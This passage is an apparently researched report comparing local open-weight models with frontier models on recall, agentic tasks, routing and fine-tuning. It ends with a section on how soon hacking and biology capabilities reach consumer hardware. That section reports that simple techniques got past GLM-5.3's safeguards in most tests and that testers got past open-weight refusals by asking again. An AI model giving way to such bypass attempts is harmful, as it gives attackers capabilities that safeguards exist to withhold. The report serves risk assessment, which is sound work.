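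Summarising is probably one of the easier chat tasks, since the prompt contains the text to summarise, but *Intelligence per Watt* does not score it separately. Dedicated speech models, rather than general language models, usually handle transcription. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper has about 1.5 billion parameters, so it fits in memory even on a phone. Scores for language models do not measure Whisper's accuracy.

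### Why these tasks suit small models

Smaller models can store fewer facts, but this matters less when the prompt contains the information needed to answer. For example, a contract names its parties, and a sentence to be translated contains the meaning the model has to convey. The gap with frontier models widens again when the text assumes outside knowledge, as the scores for knowledge-heavy translation show.

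Short answers also leave fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose a small model gets each step right 99% of the time and a large one 99.9%, and a single mistake ruins the result:

| Steps | Small model succeeds | Large model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

The same difference in reliability causes a loss of 9 points on a short task and 69 on a long one. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the loss is usually smaller.

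Competition problems take many steps to solve, but a program can check their short final answers, so developers can train small models on them with reinforcement learning. Programmers can similarly check a short program by running it.

Finally, a small model uses its limited capacity mainly for what appears often in its training data. On the same task, with answers of the same length, Gemma 4 E4B scores 19 points lower in rarer languages than in common ones, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores about one point lower.

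### Fine-tuning for one task

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on examples of one task. To save memory, many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

new weights = original weights + scale × B × A

A and B are two narrow tables of numbers. A layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights has a million numbers, but with a width of 32, A and B together have only 64,000. The original weights can stay at 4 bits during training, so it fits on a gaming card.

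Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, used this method on a single RTX 4090. Their models read a sentence with two marked names and had to output the relation between them, such as employer or place of birth. Training Qwen2.5 0.5B took about 16 hours and up to 200,000 labelled examples. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right (precision) with the share of the true relations that it finds (recall):

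F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Benchmark | Relation types | Tuned 0.5B model | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| REBEL | 268 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | – | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The tuned model led on all seven datasets. Its lead was largest on those with many relation types, which suggests that it had mostly learned how each dataset assigns its labels. A sensible answer in slightly different words counted as wrong, which probably hurt the frontier models most.

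The comparison also favoured the small model because its prompts included two solved examples, while the frontier models got none, and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning. A version of the 0.5B model tuned and tested without examples in its prompts averaged 0.71, barely ahead of GPT-5.4. A 3B Llama model averaged 0.82 under the same conditions, so fine-tuning still gave an advantage in a fairer test. Christou and Tsoumakas conclude that this advantage comes from adapting to the task, and that small models are not inherently better.

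A tuned model can also fail in unexpected ways. One 3B model gave labels that belonged to other datasets and averaged 0.28. Another wrote out reasoning where the label should have been and scored zero. Both problems disappeared when the training and test prompts included examples.

People without thousands of labelled examples can use a stronger model to generate them. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) trained a contract-reading model called Olava Extract on about 90,000 labels from a frontier model, after other AI models had filtered out poor ones. On 24 contracts that lawyers had labelled by hand, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.82 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.78 for GPT-5.4. Olava Extract was weakest on sums of money that it had to convert or add up. The result supports fine-tuning in general, but the sample is small and the researchers work for the company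 that developed the model. They also ran it uncompressed on two data-centre chips, so the result does not show how well it would perform on a laptop.

Professional translation is another example. In a human evaluation of video game texts, Hy-MT3 30B A3B scored 89.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.7 and GPT-5.5 88.6. Two general-purpose local models of similar size scored about 83. Tencent built this test with one of its own game teams.

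### Routing between device and cloud

A router is a program that keeps a query on the device if it predicts that the local model can handle it, and otherwise sends the query to a frontier model. Most routers predict difficulty from the query alone, so they sometimes choose the wrong model.

Suppose that 70% of queries are easy, meaning that both models answer them acceptably. The local model fails on the other 30%, and the cloud model succeeds on a third of those. This gives overall success rates of 70% and 80%, close to those of Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Intelligence per Watt*. Suppose also that a cloud answer costs 1 cent and a local one costs 0.1 cents in electricity. For a router that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of query:

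share sent to the cloud = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

cost per query = 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.44 cents

acceptable answers = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × ⅓ = 0.78

| Method | Sent to the cloud | Acceptable answers | Cost of 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the device | 0% | 70% | $1.00 |
| Everything in the cloud | 100% | 80% | $10.00 |
| Perfect router | 30% | 80% | $3.70 |
| Router right 80% of the time | 38% | 78% | $4.42 |
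| Router right 60% of the time | 46% | 76% | $5.14 |

The 80% router cuts the cost by more than half and loses 2 points of quality. The quality loss is small because the cloud model also fails on most of the hard queries. If the cloud model could answer all of them, the same router would reach 94% instead of 100%, a loss of 6 points. Routing mistakes therefore reduce quality more as frontier models get better at hard problems.

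Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of traffic in which 80.2 million queries were split between four small models on M4 Max machines and Qwen3 235B in the cloud. A perfect router cut costs by 74% and energy use by 80%. A router that was right 80% of the time cut costs by 59% and energy use by 64%, with no loss of quality. Quality held because the simulation assumes that every misrouted query goes to the cloud model, whereas a real router would also leave some hard queries on the device. The 80% accuracy is plausible, since the researchers cite 70% to 85% for an existing router called RouteLLM.

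The energy savings come from using smaller models. When both chips run the same model one query at a time, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip gets about 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max. The B200's advantage in energy per answer grows when it serves many users at once.

Another approach is for the local model to answer first and to send the query to a cloud model only if the answer fails a check. This works well for short programs with tests, or for extracted text that a program can look up in the original document. It works less well for open questions, because no check on the device can reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones, and each failure adds the time the local model spent answering to the user's wait.

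Routing also weakens privacy, one of the main reasons for running a model at home. The 80% router still sends 38% of queries off the device, and it chooses them by difficulty, regardless of how private they are. Anyone with confidential material needs a separate rule that keeps it on the device, and has to accept the local model's answer even when the question is hard.

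## Where do they still fall short?

Local models fall furthest behind when they have to recall facts or carry out long tasks on their own. Qwen3.8 27B, one of the best models for a gaming graphics card, answers 17% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge, while Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79%. The newest local models guess less than those of early 2026, but they don't seem to recall more facts. Web search can supply many of the missing facts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long tasks at a computer's command line, Qwen3.8 27B succeeds in 6% of attempts. A person still needs to check the work on long tasks.

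### Factual recall

AA-Omniscience consists of short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. Models get no search tools and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident.

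The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points, so a model that declined every question would score 0 and would have placed fourth among the 36 models in the original test. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest instead of declining, so its net score was about −10.

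In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched lower settings of GPT-5 on the overall index, but they scored −42 and −45 on this test, while Artificial Analysis gave both GPT-5 settings −10. Newer frontier models were already well ahead of GPT-5 by then. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at +20, Gemini 3.1 Pro at +33, and the best open-weight model of any size, Kimi K2.6, at +6.

Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and drops those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The number of wrong answers follows from a model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it fails to answer correctly:

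wrong answers = hallucination rate × (100% − accuracy)

Artificial Analysis reports 17.3% accuracy and a 28.6% hallucination rate for Qwen3.8 27B, so the model answers 23.7% of questions incorrectly and its net score is about −6. The table also includes Gemma 4 31B, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B*, and Claude Fable 5.2. Figures are rounded.

| Out of 100 questions | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Fable 5.2 |
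|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 20 | 79 |
| Wrong | 24 | 68 | 12 |
| Declined or partly correct | 59 | 12 | 9 |
| Net score | −6 | −49 | 67 |
| Hallucination rate | 29% | 86% | 57% |
| Correct share of right and wrong answers | 42% | 23% | 87% |

Qwen3.8 27B, released four months after Gemma 4 31B, scores more than 40 points higher despite getting slightly fewer questions right. The whole improvement comes from declining questions that Gemma 4 31B answers wrongly. The two models have different developers, so this comparison alone can't show a trend, but scores for Alibaba's own models also rose, from −42 for Qwen3.5 27B to −6 for Qwen3.8 27B on a harder set of questions.

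The hallucination rate can mislead anyone choosing a model, because it covers only the questions a model can't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has twice the rate of Qwen3.8 27B because it guesses more often on those questions, but there are so few of them that its users see about half as many wrong answers. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which runs on a phone, has a rate of 8%, one of the three lowest of all models. Small models can therefore be trained to decline questions they can't answer, but users still don't get the facts they need.

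### How much a parameter can store

Larger models generally recall more facts. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Qwen3.6 35B A3B answered 19% of questions correctly, according to Doubleword, a company that sells access to open-weight models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 22% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and 30% for Qwen3.5 397B. Thinking Machines' Inkling Small, with 276 billion parameters, scored 31%, and Inkling, which is more than three times as large, scored 40%. Artificial Analysis (2026) called Inkling Small's lower accuracy typical of smaller models.

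Research on storage capacity offers a partial explanation. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies and counted how many bits of information the models could reproduce. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one date out of the 73,000 days in 200 years takes about 16 bits:

log₂(73,000) ≈ 16

The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. In 2025, Morris and colleagues used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. These rates give the following capacities:

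| Bits per parameter | 4B model | 30B model | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (facts seen about 100 times) | 0.5 GB | 3.75 GB | 125 GB |
| 2 (facts seen about 1,000 times) | 1 GB | 7.5 GB | 250 GB |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 1.8 GB | 13.5 GB | 450 GB |

At 2 bits per parameter, a 4B model could store 500 million dates and a 30B model 3.75 billion, ignoring the space needed to record whose dates they are. That sounds like enough for nearly any expert question. But a fact known mainly to experts may appear only a handful of times in the training data, far below the 100 repetitions in the experiment. Such facts also compete with everything else in the data. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 32B on 18 trillion tokens, and at 2 bits per parameter it could keep this much of each token on average:

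64 billion bits ÷ 18 trillion tokens ≈ 0.004 bits per token

Training on more text makes a small model better at predicting language in general, but it doesn't enlarge this store.

These numbers are only a rough guide in practice, because both studies used models far smaller than 30B, and a real model's parameters also have to encode grammar, programming and methods of reasoning. Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's results fits real models poorly. In their tests, simple rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter, which would erase about two-thirds of the knowledge in a model filled to capacity. But Lian and colleagues' 4-bit copies lost at most 4 points on general knowledge questions. Those copies used a better rounding method, and reasoning can help with multiple-choice questions. The models may also have had spare capacity.

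Size doesn't explain all of the frontier's lead. Going from Qwen3.6 35B A3B to Qwen3.5 397B multiplied the parameters by 11 and added 11 points of accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), 37 points above the larger Qwen model. If each 11-fold increase in size added another 11 points, closing that gap would take more than a quadrillion parameters, which is implausible. Better training data or methods probably contribute, and extra size may too. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* (The Decoder) suggests that Claude Fable 5 is unusually large, based on the link between size and accuracy among open-weight models.

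Longer reasoning helps little with recall, because a model can't work out the date of a court ruling the way it can work out an unfamiliar sum. In April, Artificial Analysis concluded that models under 32 billion parameters could not close the recall gap through reasoning effort alone.

### Letting the model search

The main remedy is to let the model look facts up. The software queries a search engine or a local collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt, and the model answers from them. This helps because local models are much better at reading facts than at recalling them.

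A 27B model with web search, running on a single graphics card, reportedly scored 95.7% on SimpleQA, but this result is best treated as unconfirmed until an outside tester repeats it. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, when its GPT-4o model answered about 38% of them correctly without search. If confirmed, the score would show that a system on cheap hardware can find and copy isolated facts very reliably.

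A score of 95.7% on SimpleQA with web search would not show that an open-weight model knows those facts, or that it has caught up with frontier models. SimpleQA uses questions with a single, undisputed answer that a web page supports, so they are well suited to a search engine. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous, which leaves a better model almost no room to score higher. The questions and answers are also public, so a search may find the answer key itself.

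Research often requires several facts that build on one another. If each look-up succeeds 95.7% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of three look-ups succeeds 88% of the time and a chain of ten succeeds 64% of the time.

Search also depends on the model noticing that it needs to search. Suppose a local model looks something up only when it would otherwise have declined, and that search then gives the right answer 95.7% of the time. Using the AA-Omniscience results above, and counting the partly correct answers as declined:

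Qwen3.8 27B: 17.3 + 0.957 × 59.0 ≈ 74% correct

Gemma 4 31B: 19.9 + 0.957 × 11.6 ≈ 31% correct

The first figure is close to what Claude Fable 5.2 achieves from memory. It is optimistic, because expert facts are harder to find than the answers to SimpleQA, but it shows why declining more questions is useful even if the model learns nothing new. Searching for every question would avoid Gemma 4 31B's problem, but users would wait longer for answers.

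A model that can search the web still needs some knowledge of its own. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. It also has to judge which of two conflicting pages is more credible. A web search reveals the query to the search company, so someone who runs a model at home for privacy may prefer a downloaded encyclopedia, which covers fewer specialist facts than the web.

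### Long agentic work

Local models trail the frontier by more on Terminal-Bench Hard than on older tests of agentic work such as SWE-bench Verified. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, cites SWE-bench Verified scores of 77.2% for Qwen3.6 27B and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench Hard, Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that Gemma 4 31B scored 36%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 and 27% for GPT-5 at its low setting.

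Newer tests have longer or harder tasks, and on several of them local models score close to zero:

| Test | What the model does | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line tasks, older set | 79.8% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line tasks, harder set | 5.6% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research at the command line | 0.5% | 0% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes that a software project's maintainer would accept | 14.9% | 0% |
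| AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business apps | 48.2% | 4.9% |
| AA-Briefcase | office projects (Elo rating) | 1,391 | 378 |

Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Qwen3.8 27B succeeded in about 11 of 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and one of 210 on Terminal-Bench-Science. On FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, more than three times Qwen3.8 27B's score, although Anthropic's set-up may differ from Artificial Analysis's. Tuning may partly explain why the gap is narrow on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, unlike FrontierCode's.

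Office work is the exception. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at its medium setting to 1,000 on AA-Briefcase, so by the usual Elo formula Qwen3.8 27B should win about nine in ten comparisons against GPT-5.5, which came out only four months earlier. On GDPval-AA, another test of office work, Qwen3.8 27B is rated 1,427. That is 173 points below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that Artificial Analysis uses as the fixed point of the scale, so Qwen3.8 27B should win about 27% of comparisons against it.

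The weights of the Intelligence Index show how much these results matter to the overall gap. Each category is worth 25 points:

| Category | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 2.8 | 0 |
| Science | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Total | 20 | 4 |

Qwen3.8 27B earns only 3.3 of the 50 points for coding and science, while Claude Fable 5.2 must earn at least 20. Fable scores 65 overall, with about 10 of the 15 points for AA-Omniscience and at most 35 points from everything else outside coding and science.

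Running a simulated business exposes a similar weakness. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, the hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B A3B finished with $463, which is $37 less than it started with. The best model finished with $16,843.

Phone-sized models struggle with much shorter tasks. In *Gemma 4*, Google DeepMind reports that its 31B model scored 86.4% on simulated customer service for a shop, while E4B scored 57.5% and E2B, the smallest, scored 29.4%.

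### Small error rates over 100 steps

When a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, compared with 90% for a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

Models can also correct their mistakes, which changes the calculation:

success = (1 − error rate × share of errors left uncorrected)^steps

| Steps that go wrong | Errors the model corrects | Success over 100 steps |
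|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 13% |
| 2% | half | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | none | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% |

A model that corrects 90% of its mistakes does far better than one that corrects none, even if it makes twice as many. Noticing errors may therefore matter more than avoiding them on long tasks.

The same formula gives the length of task that a model completes half the time:

steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ rate of uncorrected errors

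A model that makes an uncorrected error on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 0.1% the length rises to about 690. METR's time horizon measures this length by how long the task takes a human. Judging by ECI scores, Claude Fable 5.2 could complete tasks 16 to 37 times as long as the best models that run on a gaming card can. If errors were equally likely at every step, its rate of uncorrected errors would have to be 16 to 37 times lower than theirs. That multiple is converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR on a local model.

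In practice, errors are unevenly spread. Some tasks depend on one hard step that a small model never gets right, however many times it tries. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, because the model keeps reading its own faulty work. Both effects make it risky to predict success on long tasks from results on short ones.

### Many requirements, long documents and other languages

The arithmetic for steps also applies to a single answer that has to meet many requirements. GDP.pdf tests models on professional documents that average 46 pages, with about 13 criteria per task, and the main score counts only answers that meet every criterion. Qwen3.8 27B scores 16.4% and Gemma 4 31B scores 6.0%. If the criteria were independent, the newer model would be meeting about 87% of them:

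0.87¹³ ≈ 0.16

A reader who checked one requirement at a time would find the answers mostly good, but five out of six would still need fixing.

Finding information in a long text is less of a problem for the larger local models. On AA-LCR, which uses documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, Qwen3.8 27B scores 82.0% and Gemma 4 31B scores 69.7%. The phone-sized Gemma 4 E4B scored only 18% with reasoning switched off, according to Artificial Analysis data reproduced in Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning)*. Combining scattered information is harder. Qwen3.8 27B scores 22.8% on MLCR-AA, where the model must assemble an answer from fragmented medical records without contradicting them.

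Smaller models are also worse at following precise instructions. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow unusual constraints that a program can verify, Gemma 4 31B scores 75.6% and the smaller E4B, run without reasoning, scores 40.5%. Part of that gap comes from the lack of reasoning rather than from size.

Google reports that its 31B model scored 85.2% on general knowledge questions in several languages, while E4B scored 69.4% and E2B 60.0%. Gaps in rarer languages can be much wider than an average over languages suggests. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, had a 28-point deficit in Tencent's translation tests with Tibetan and Uyghur.

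### One software company's experience

Ellis runs a small infrastructure software company and has used local models for coding, customer support and data analysis. The account covers one team and has no controlled comparison, but it describes failures that benchmark scores don't show.

The most frequent failure was looping. Ellis asked Qwen3.6 27B to suggest new commands for one of the company's tools. The model made some reasonable suggestions, then repeated the same five for half an hour while the graphics card drew 600 watts. In another task, it got the indentation wrong in a small Python program it was writing, damaged the file while trying to repair it, then kept reporting that it was stuck. A colleague similarly saw the model reach the limit of its ability without asking for help.

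Other mistakes were harder to spot. When asked for a full report on a computer, an earlier model on a 24 GB card read file after file until its context was full, then invented file names. Asking only for a quick look around produced a clear report. One model read 27.3K as 273,000, ten times too high, and Ellis caught the error only by checking thoroughly. Another concluded that a customer was likely to leave because it had few functions installed, but missed that the customer ran them many times a day. In code review, Qwen reported timing bugs that didn't exist.

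Compression can't fully explain the loops. Ellis found them worst in heavily compressed copies, but the model that repeated its suggestions seems to have been an 8-bit copy with an uncompressed cache, running on a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. The settings may have contributed, since the published configuration cut reasoning off after 2,048 tokens and the looping increased around the time the team switched reasoning back on. Qwen3.6 27B is also a generation older than Qwen3.8 27B, which may loop less.

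The same set-up was useful for a narrow task under supervision. The team used it to analyse customer data they would not send to a cloud service, and found that one customer had under-reported its licences for over a year. The recovered revenue covered the price of the card, about $12,000. Ellis still leaves long, unattended coding work to cloud models.

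## How soon do dangerous capabilities reach consumer hardware?

Open-weight models match the hacking ability of frontier models about four to seven months later, if models too large for consumer hardware are included. Nobody seems to have measured the lag for models that run on a gaming graphics card. Adding up the delays at each stage gives an estimate of about 15 months, but anything from 6 to 24 is plausible. There is even less evidence on biology, and the only test of models that fit on consumer hardware dates from August 2025.

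### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It can also repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

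Most people would have to rent servers to run the largest open-weight models, so a hosting company can still refuse to serve them. *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* contrasts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has about 743 billion parameters and normally needs data-centre chips, with Qwen3.8 27B, which runs offline. No provider can refuse service or notice misuse when a model runs on a private machine.

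Safeguards on recent open-weight models are weak even before anyone modifies them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's testers had a similar experience. They met few refusals from open-weight models and got around those by asking again.

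### The lag in cyber security, for models of any size

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the ECI that covers only cyber security. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the researchers calculate it:

1. They add 34 cyber security benchmarks to the general index, which contains almost none, and fit the whole index again.
2. They keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from that fit, and estimate each model's capability again from its cyber scores alone.
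3. They repeat the calculation on 2,000 random samples of the data to get a 90% interval.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) place the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The frontier had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

The figure of 6 to 7 months is the time from those two releases to October, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, when the lag was only about four to six months. Edwards and Emberson found a similar lag in general ability, four or six months depending on the matching rule, so it is hard to tell whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber security.

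AISI tests models directly, using short tasks and cyber ranges. A model gets five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that each require one skill. The cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Open-weight model | Frontier model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
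| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| 32-step range | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |
| Three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 5 months |

The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42.

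These tests leave out much of a real attack. AISI's July ranges had no active defenders. The first version of Epoch AI's cyber index, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, used about fifteen benchmarks that mostly covered one part of an attack, turning a known weakness into a working exploit. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

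None of the open-weight models in the table fits on a laptop or gaming card in normal use. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), while the laptop with the most memory has 128 GB.

### Tests of models that fit

The evidence for smaller models comes mainly from security companies, and none of it gives a lag in months. TrustedSec's *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* cites a survey in which only about a quarter of papers had tested local or small models. TrustedSec tested several on a deliberately insecure practice website. According to Mark0's summary of the results, models with 24 to 31 billion parameters passed up to 98.5% of the time on single steps but did badly on tasks that took several steps. TrustedSec tested no frontier model for comparison.

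SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that Qwen3.6 35B A3B, running on a Mac laptop, found security flaws in source code almost as well as frontier cloud models, but only inside software that guided its work. MindFort's *How good is Qwen 3.8 for cybersecurity* reports that Qwen3.8 27B, running on a single graphics card, found 45 confirmed flaws in websites, the same number as GPT-5.5, which is four months older. That total counts minor and serious flaws equally, and GPT-5.5 decided which findings were real.

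These results suggest that local models are close behind frontier models at spotting weaknesses, a task they can split into small pieces. The results provide little evidence about whole attacks, because no published test seems to have run a local model on a range like AISI's.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, may narrow the capability gap between large and local models. *We have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) estimates that the hardware to run it costs $5,000 to $15,000, a range that includes a laptop with 128 GB of memory. However, the results for the full GLM-5.3 don't show how capable the smaller model is.

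### Biology

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, both of which run on consumer hardware. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, before the release, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking competitions. It still did worse than o3, a hosted model released almost four months earlier. OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most marginally ahead of other open-weight models. gpt-oss therefore lagged behind hosted models by at least about four months, but the test gives no upper limit.

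Nobody seems to have published a similar test for the local models of late 2026. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones, but it doesn't separate out the open-weight models that fit on consumer hardware. It also found that the most cautious hosted model refused almost all dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

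Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By December 2026, the best models that run on a gaming card roughly matched the general ability of frontier models from August to December 2025. The missing measurements matter because, if the general lag carried over to biology, some local models could already be at the level that worried those developers.

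### Adding up the stages

A capability has to pass through three stages to get from a frontier model to a gaming card. The estimates below are in months.

| Stage | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model to open-weight model of any size (cyber) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Large open-weight model to gaming-card model (general ability) | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Loss from 4-bit compression | 0 | 1 | 1 |
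| Total | 6 | 15 | 24 |

The second stage is the most uncertain. Its short estimate comes from Qwen3.8 27B, which came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index two months after that model's release. The middle one is the difference between the general lags of the two groups, 12 to 16 months for gaming-card models and 4 to 6 for open-weight models of any size. The long one applies the densing law to GLM-5.3 and a 30B model:

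3.5 months × log₂(743 ÷ 30) ≈ 16 months

That is probably too long, because a mixture-of-experts model such as GLM-5.3 usually does worse than a dense model of the same total size. The short extreme also requires every stage to be short, and the long extreme requires every stage to be long.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Under the middle estimate, a model running on a gaming graphics card would be able to do the same in July 2027. The full range is October 2026 to April 2028. October 2026 has passed, and no independent test seems to show a local model at that level.

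The delay can also be expressed as a difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported AISI's estimate that the length of cyber task a frontier model completes 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months. A lag of 15 months would then mean tasks about nine times as long:

2^(15 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 9

Running a model too large for a PC's memory from disk does little to bring dangerous capabilities to consumer hardware sooner, because it is so slow. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. A gaming PC that runs GLM-5.2 at 0.4 tokens per second would take 72 days to generate that many, while Qwen3.6 35B A3B on a 24 GB card would take under seven hours.

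### Why dangerous tasks may follow a different schedule

Work in biology draws on broad specialist knowledge, which small models recall poorly. Web search can supply some of the missing facts, but OpenAI's version of gpt-oss trailed o3 even with a browser.

A whole cyberattack takes many steps, and AISI found that open-weight models lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on the 32-step range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Local models do even worse on long tasks, so their lag on whole attacks could exceed the 15 months.

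Other factors could shorten the delay. Fine-tuning can make a small model unusually good at one narrow task without the improvement showing up in a benchmark average. A local model that complies is also useful to someone whose requests every hosted model refuses, even if it is a year behind the frontier. For that person, the relevant comparison is with the best model that will help, not with the frontier.

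### The lag as time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models before others get similar ones without safeguards. For example, Anthropic at first gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say this gave defenders a head start of about five months. The further delay before a capability reaches a gaming graphics card helps only against people who depend on their own computer. Well-funded groups can buy or rent servers, so defenders who face them have only until the large open-weight model comes out.

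The main objection is that finding a flaw does not protect anyone until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. A rush of fixes could therefore temporarily increase the danger, especially for organisations that update slowly.

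### Limits on frontier developers alone

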